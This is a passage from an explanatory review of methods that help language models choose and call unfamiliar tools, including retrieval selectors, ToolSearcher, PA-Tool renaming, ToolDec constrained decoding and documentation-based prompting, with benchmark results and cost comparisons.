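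Maverick won on TaskBench by eight requests out of 103. Its best workflow skips the planning stage, so Zhou and colleagues suspect that planning needs some knowledge of the domain. TaskBench's catalogues contain only 23 to 40 tools. Their descriptions would probably fit in one prompt, so a company with a catalogue of this size may not need to search it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone raised the score on all four new collections at every model size. In Laskar and colleagues' experiments, SFT on one dataset lowered scores on another more often than it raised them. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhou and colleagues' models always plan and select tools through the same prompts and output format, whatever the tools. The SynthAPI study had the same advantage. The starting models also ran with their reasoning mode off, because with it on they tended to use up their token allowance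 before answering. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to reason briefly.

These scores measure only the choice of tools, because no model in the study fills in an argument or runs a call. The design also assumes that each substep needs one tool and doesn't depend on another substep's output, which isn't true of many APIs. To renew a loan, the library's model may first have to call `list_loans` for the internal loan number, although the borrower never asked for a list. Zhou and colleagues removed tools from the ToolBench reference answers if the request gave no reason to choose them. This could remove a helper tool like `list_loans`, and a model that overlooked it would still get full marks.

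The search method is easy to replace. Zhou and colleagues swapped BM25 for COLT, a retriever that matches texts by meaning and was trained on ToolBench. Success on G3 rose at every model size without further training of the Qwen3 models.

### ToolSearcher and whole tasks in AppWorld

A better choice of tools is useful only if it leads to more completed tasks. Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *ToolSearcher* by passing the chosen tools to another model, gpt-5-mini, which wrote the code that called them.

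Their search model can query the catalogue several times and change its plan after each set of results. They trained it with RL on StableToolBench requests and a catalogue of about 16,000 tools. For the first 30% of the data, each search covered a single category, so the results were similar and the model had to learn to tell them apart. A search earned a reward when it was the first to find a needed tool, and a larger one if other attempts at the same request had missed that tool. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the final selection earned a reward only if the searches had found every needed tool.

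The AppWorld test used apps that were absent from the training data. F1 combines precision and recall as in the plan reward above, but here it measures the choice of tools. GSPO, Search-R1 and GDPO are other RL methods.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, F1 | Qwen2.5 7B, tasks completed (%) | Qwen3 4B, F1 | Qwen3 4B, tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 13.3 | 0.436 | 15.2 |
| GSPO | 0.478 | 12.3 | 0.400 | 13.3 |
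| Search-R1 | 0.455 | 18.1 | 0.555 | 31.4 |
| GDPO | 0.483 | 27.7 | 0.475 | 29.6 |
| ToolSearcher | 0.514 | 33.4 | 0.562 | 37.2 |

ToolSearcher more than doubled the share of completed tasks for both models. Its 6-point lead over the next-best method is small, at about six tasks if the test had 105 tasks, which is consistent with the percentages.

GSPO raised the 7B model's F1 by 0.15, but gpt-5-mini completed slightly fewer tasks with the tools the 7B model selected. One missing tool can make a task impossible even if all the others are right. GSPO improved the 4B model's tool selection on StableToolBench from 0.408 to 0.473 but made it worse on AppWorld. A retrieval model can therefore become too specialised in its training catalogue, just as a calling model can.

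Large general models are still somewhat better at selecting tools. On StableToolBench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.569 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.560 without special training, compared with 0.531 for the 4B ToolSearcher model. A small selector's main advantage is that it costs less to run.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

A model that has found the right schema may still write the wrong tool name. If the library had called its tool `circ_ext`, a small model might call `renew_loan` instead because that name seems more natural. PA-Tool, proposed in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, replaces the tool's name with one the model generates.

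The model reads the tool's description and suggests 32 names. For each suggestion sᵢ, a program counts the others that are spelled almost the same:

φ(sᵢ) = number of other suggestions sⱼ with edit distance(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × ℓ

The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, and ℓ is the length of the longest suggestion. The program picks the name with the highest φ. If several names tie, it picks the one closest to the model's single most likely answer. It chooses parameter names the same way, and the harness then translates between the new names and the real ones.

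For a calorie-counting tool called `DietTool`, the model suggested `diet_tracker` five times and `diet_insights` four times. PA-Tool chose `diet_insights`, with a φ of 4. Exact repeats evidently don't count towards φ, or the five copies of `diet_tracker` would have scored at least as high. The idea is that a cluster of similar names indicates a pattern that was common in the model's pretraining data. φ rose when the researchers repeatedly trained models on a set of tool schemas, which supports this idea.

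The researchers also compared renaming with fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 examples from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing among 199 tools, and tested it on other MetaTool requests and on RoTBench, whose tools were new to it. The table shows how often the model chose correctly, in per cent:

| Version | MetaTool, similar tools | MetaTool, no suitable tool | MetaTool, several tools | RoTBench |
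|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.2 | 55.1 | 79.8 | 58.1 |
| Renamed tools | 72.7 | 67.2 | 89.9 | 68.6 |
| SFT | 71.2 | 57.1 | 82.8 | 61.0 |
| SFT, twice the data | 71.2 | 58.1 | 81.8 | 59.1 |
| SFT and renamed tools | 72.7 | 57.1 | 89.9 | 65.7 |

Renaming beat fine-tuning in all four columns, with the largest leads on "no suitable tool" and RoTBench. RoTBench has only 105 requests, so renaming's lead there is eight requests. Fine-tuning did better on a fifth test, which involved choosing a tool for a particular kind of user, by 77.6% to 75.9%. But doubling the fine-tuning data didn't help on these unseen tools, while PA-Tool could generate names for them too.

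Renaming helps less when the model has to do more than choose a tool. On τ-bench's retail tasks, it raised Llama's success rate from 9.7% to 11.1%. Larger models also benefited less on average, and Llama 3.3 70B's results hardly changed. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most of their models still performed well with random tool names as long as the descriptions remained.

Three annotators with software development experience compared the old and new names of all 199 MetaTool tools, since names chosen for a model might confuse people. They preferred the new name in about half of their responses and the old one in about a tenth. They found `ascii_converter` much clearer than `Figlet`, the old name of a tool that turns text into lettering made of characters. But `ProductComparison` became the vaguer `compare_options`.

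### A state machine built from the list of tools

Constrained decoding prevents wrong names more directly. *Syntax Error-Free and Generalizable Tool Use for LLMs via Finite-State Decoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ToolDec, which builds a finite-state machine from the names and argument types of the available tools. Each state lists the tokens that may come next.

If the available tools are `add`, `exp`, `square` and `sqrt`, ToolDec permits only the tokens "add", "exp" and "sq" when the model opens a call. If the model writes "sq", it must continue with "uare" or "rt". After "square", it must write an opening bracket, the digits of a number and a closing bracket before it returns to ordinary text. At each step, ToolDec rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they add up to 1. For example, if the model gives "uare" a probability of 0.3, "rt" 0.1 and all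 the forbidden tokens together 0.6, rescaling raises "uare" to 0.75 and "rt" to 0.25. To add a new tool such as `renew_loan`, the developer adds its name and argument types to the finite-state machine.

Zhang and colleagues first applied this to ToolLLaMA on two sets of ToolBench requests, one of which uses categories absent from its training data:

| Requests | ToolLLaMA, pass rate | With ToolDec, pass rate | ToolLLaMA, tasks with an invalid call | With ToolDec, tasks with an invalid call |
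|---|---|---|---|---|
| New categories | 32% | 42% | 39% | 0% |
| Several tools from one collection | 18% | 34% | 47% | 0% |

Most of the invalid calls named a tool that didn't exist. ToolDec improved the fine-tuned model on unseen tools without further training, but more than half of the tasks still failed even once every call was valid.

A test on 68 arithmetic problems is even clearer evidence that making calls valid may improve accuracy only slightly. ToolkenGPT made at least one invalid call in 19 of the problems (27.9%). ToolDec eliminated these errors, and accuracy rose from 10.3% to 13.2%, a gain of two correct answers.

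ToolDec can also choose a tool from its name alone, with no documentation in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used 4 of 13 arithmetic tools to train a single token that starts a call to any tool, then tested the model on the other 9. On problems that needed several calls, ToolDec was about eight times as accurate as ToolkenGPT trained on the same 4. But ToolkenGPT has no trained tokens for new tools, so it was very unlikely to do well on them.

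A more useful test compared ToolDec with documentation, using 55 APIs from a film database. A Vicuna model with the documentation in its prompt chose the correct sequence of calls for 15% of requests. With ToolDec and no documentation, it did so for 23%, and the prompt shrank from 1,974 tokens to 880. Zhang and colleagues didn't combine ToolDec with the documentation, so the result doesn't mean that the documentation was useless. The result also depends on clear API names, because ToolDec alone couldn't help a model guess what `circ_ext` does.

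### What constraints can and can't fix

If a borrower wants two more weeks with her book, a constraint built from the full schema affects possible mistakes as follows:

| Mistake | Does the constraint prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Calling `extend_loan`, which doesn't exist | Yes |
| Adding an invented field such as `preview` | Yes |
| Writing "fourteen" instead of 14 | Yes |
| Calling `extend_reservation` instead of `renew_loan` | No |
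| Asking for 7 days instead of 14 | No |
| Giving the receipt number where the API needs the internal loan number | No, if both are strings |
| Calling a tool when none is suitable | No, and the constraint can make it more likely |

The second row describes the fault that strict mode removed from Claude's calls to Pi's edit tool. The fault in the last row appeared in the PA-Tool experiments when models were restricted to a list of valid tool names plus the option "None". In MetaTool cases with no suitable tool, Qwen2.5 3B correctly declined to choose one 83.6% of the time without the restriction, but only 60.9% of the time with it. Both Llama models improved on the same test, so developers have to check how the restriction affects their own model.

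The same researchers also combined renaming with constrained decoding on RoTBench. These are the percentages of correct tool choices:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Constrained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.4 | 18.1 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.5 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 63.8 |

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* calls renaming and constrained decoding complementary, but for three of the four models, adding new names to the constraint slightly lowered the score. Constrained decoding also repairs the format of the whole answer, which accounts for much of Qwen's large improvement. A developer who can use constrained decoding should probably try it first, then test whether renaming adds anything.

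### Documentation in place of demonstrations

All these methods rely on a description of the tool, or at least an informative name. In 2023, developers usually also put demonstrations (example requests with the correct calls) in the prompt. Writing these for every new tool takes time. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, tested whether documentation could replace them.

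They took 200 commands for controlling Google's cloud services and renamed them, so that `gcloud compute create` became `llmvm compute make`. A keyword search chose which documentation to show. On 50 questions, GPT-3.5's commands matched the reference answers as follows, measured by F1:

| In the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations, best result | 0.19 |
| Documentation | 0.45 |
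| Both | 0.42 to 0.44 |

A few demonstrations can't cover 200 commands, and when they left something out, the model used conventions from other software. In one case it wrote `-P`, an option from a common file-copying program, instead of `--port`, which the documentation listed. On two smaller sets of tools, for questions about tables and pictures, the model did about as well with documentation alone as with 12 to 16 demonstrations.

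However, only the commands' names were new. GPT-3.5's pretraining data probably included descriptions of Google's originals, so the model may have needed the documentation mainly to match the new names to familiar commands. A company's private API could be harder to use.

*DOCSCHISEL* (2026) points out that later research mostly takes documentation as given, but some experiments show that newer models can still depend on it. Liu and colleagues found that removing the descriptions did little harm in the invented domains, where the tools had clear names, but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by 23 points.

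Examples can still help when the documentation is poor. In *PLAY2PROMPT*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model try each tool, rewrite its documentation and generate examples from the calls. This improved results for both open and commercial models. *Learning API Functionality from In-Context Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (2025) considers APIs that have recorded calls but no documentation. The harness can show the model those calls directly or have a language model write documentation from them.

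### Running costs

These methods shift the computation needed for a new tool from training to use. In Shemla and colleagues' catalogue, a tool description took up about 96 tokens. Descriptions of that length for all 1,419 tools in G3 would add about 136,000 tokens to every prompt, and those for the 11,474 in G2 would add about 1.1 million. With Zhou and colleagues' method, a request with three substeps needs one planning call and three selection calls, which together include at most 45 descriptions, or about 4,300 tokens. Another model then has to make the tool calls.

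| Method | Work when a tool arrives | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with a trained selector | Add its description to the index | One planning call, plus one selection call per substep |
| ToolSearcher | Add its description to the index | Up to eight rounds of search, with five descriptions each |
| PA-Tool | Generate new names, once for each model | Translating the names |
| ToolDec | Add its name and argument types to the state machine | No extra model calls |
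| Documentation in the prompt | Write the description | All its tokens, every time |

Retrieval is the only one of these approaches that adds many model calls. Maverick's ReAct workflow could need up to five calls for each substep, while the trained selector needs one. PA-Tool took at most 16 seconds to rename all 568 tools in RoTBench on one GPU. Names that suit one model usually help another somewhat less, so it is worth repeating the renaming after switching models. ToolDec can save time by avoiding failed tool calls, but it needs the model's token probabilities, so customers of a commercial model usually have to rely on the provider's own strict mode.

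Somebody also has to keep the descriptions accurate, and more text isn't always better. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiment, results improved as they included more of each command's documentation, up to about 600 words, and then got worse, though newer models can handle longer prompts. Shortening descriptions can also reduce accuracy. When models condensed them to a sentence or two in the PA-Tool paper, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy with similar tools fell from 55.0% to 45.3%, although it became better at recognising that no tool was suitable.

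Wording also affects search, because Zhou and colleagues' keyword index treats "renew" and "renewal" as different words. A description that uses only one may not match a substep that uses the other. An outdated description is worse, because it gives wrong information to the search, the renaming and the model that writes the call. If `days` starts counting from the current date, the library doesn't need to retrain anything, but it must update that line of the schema the same day.
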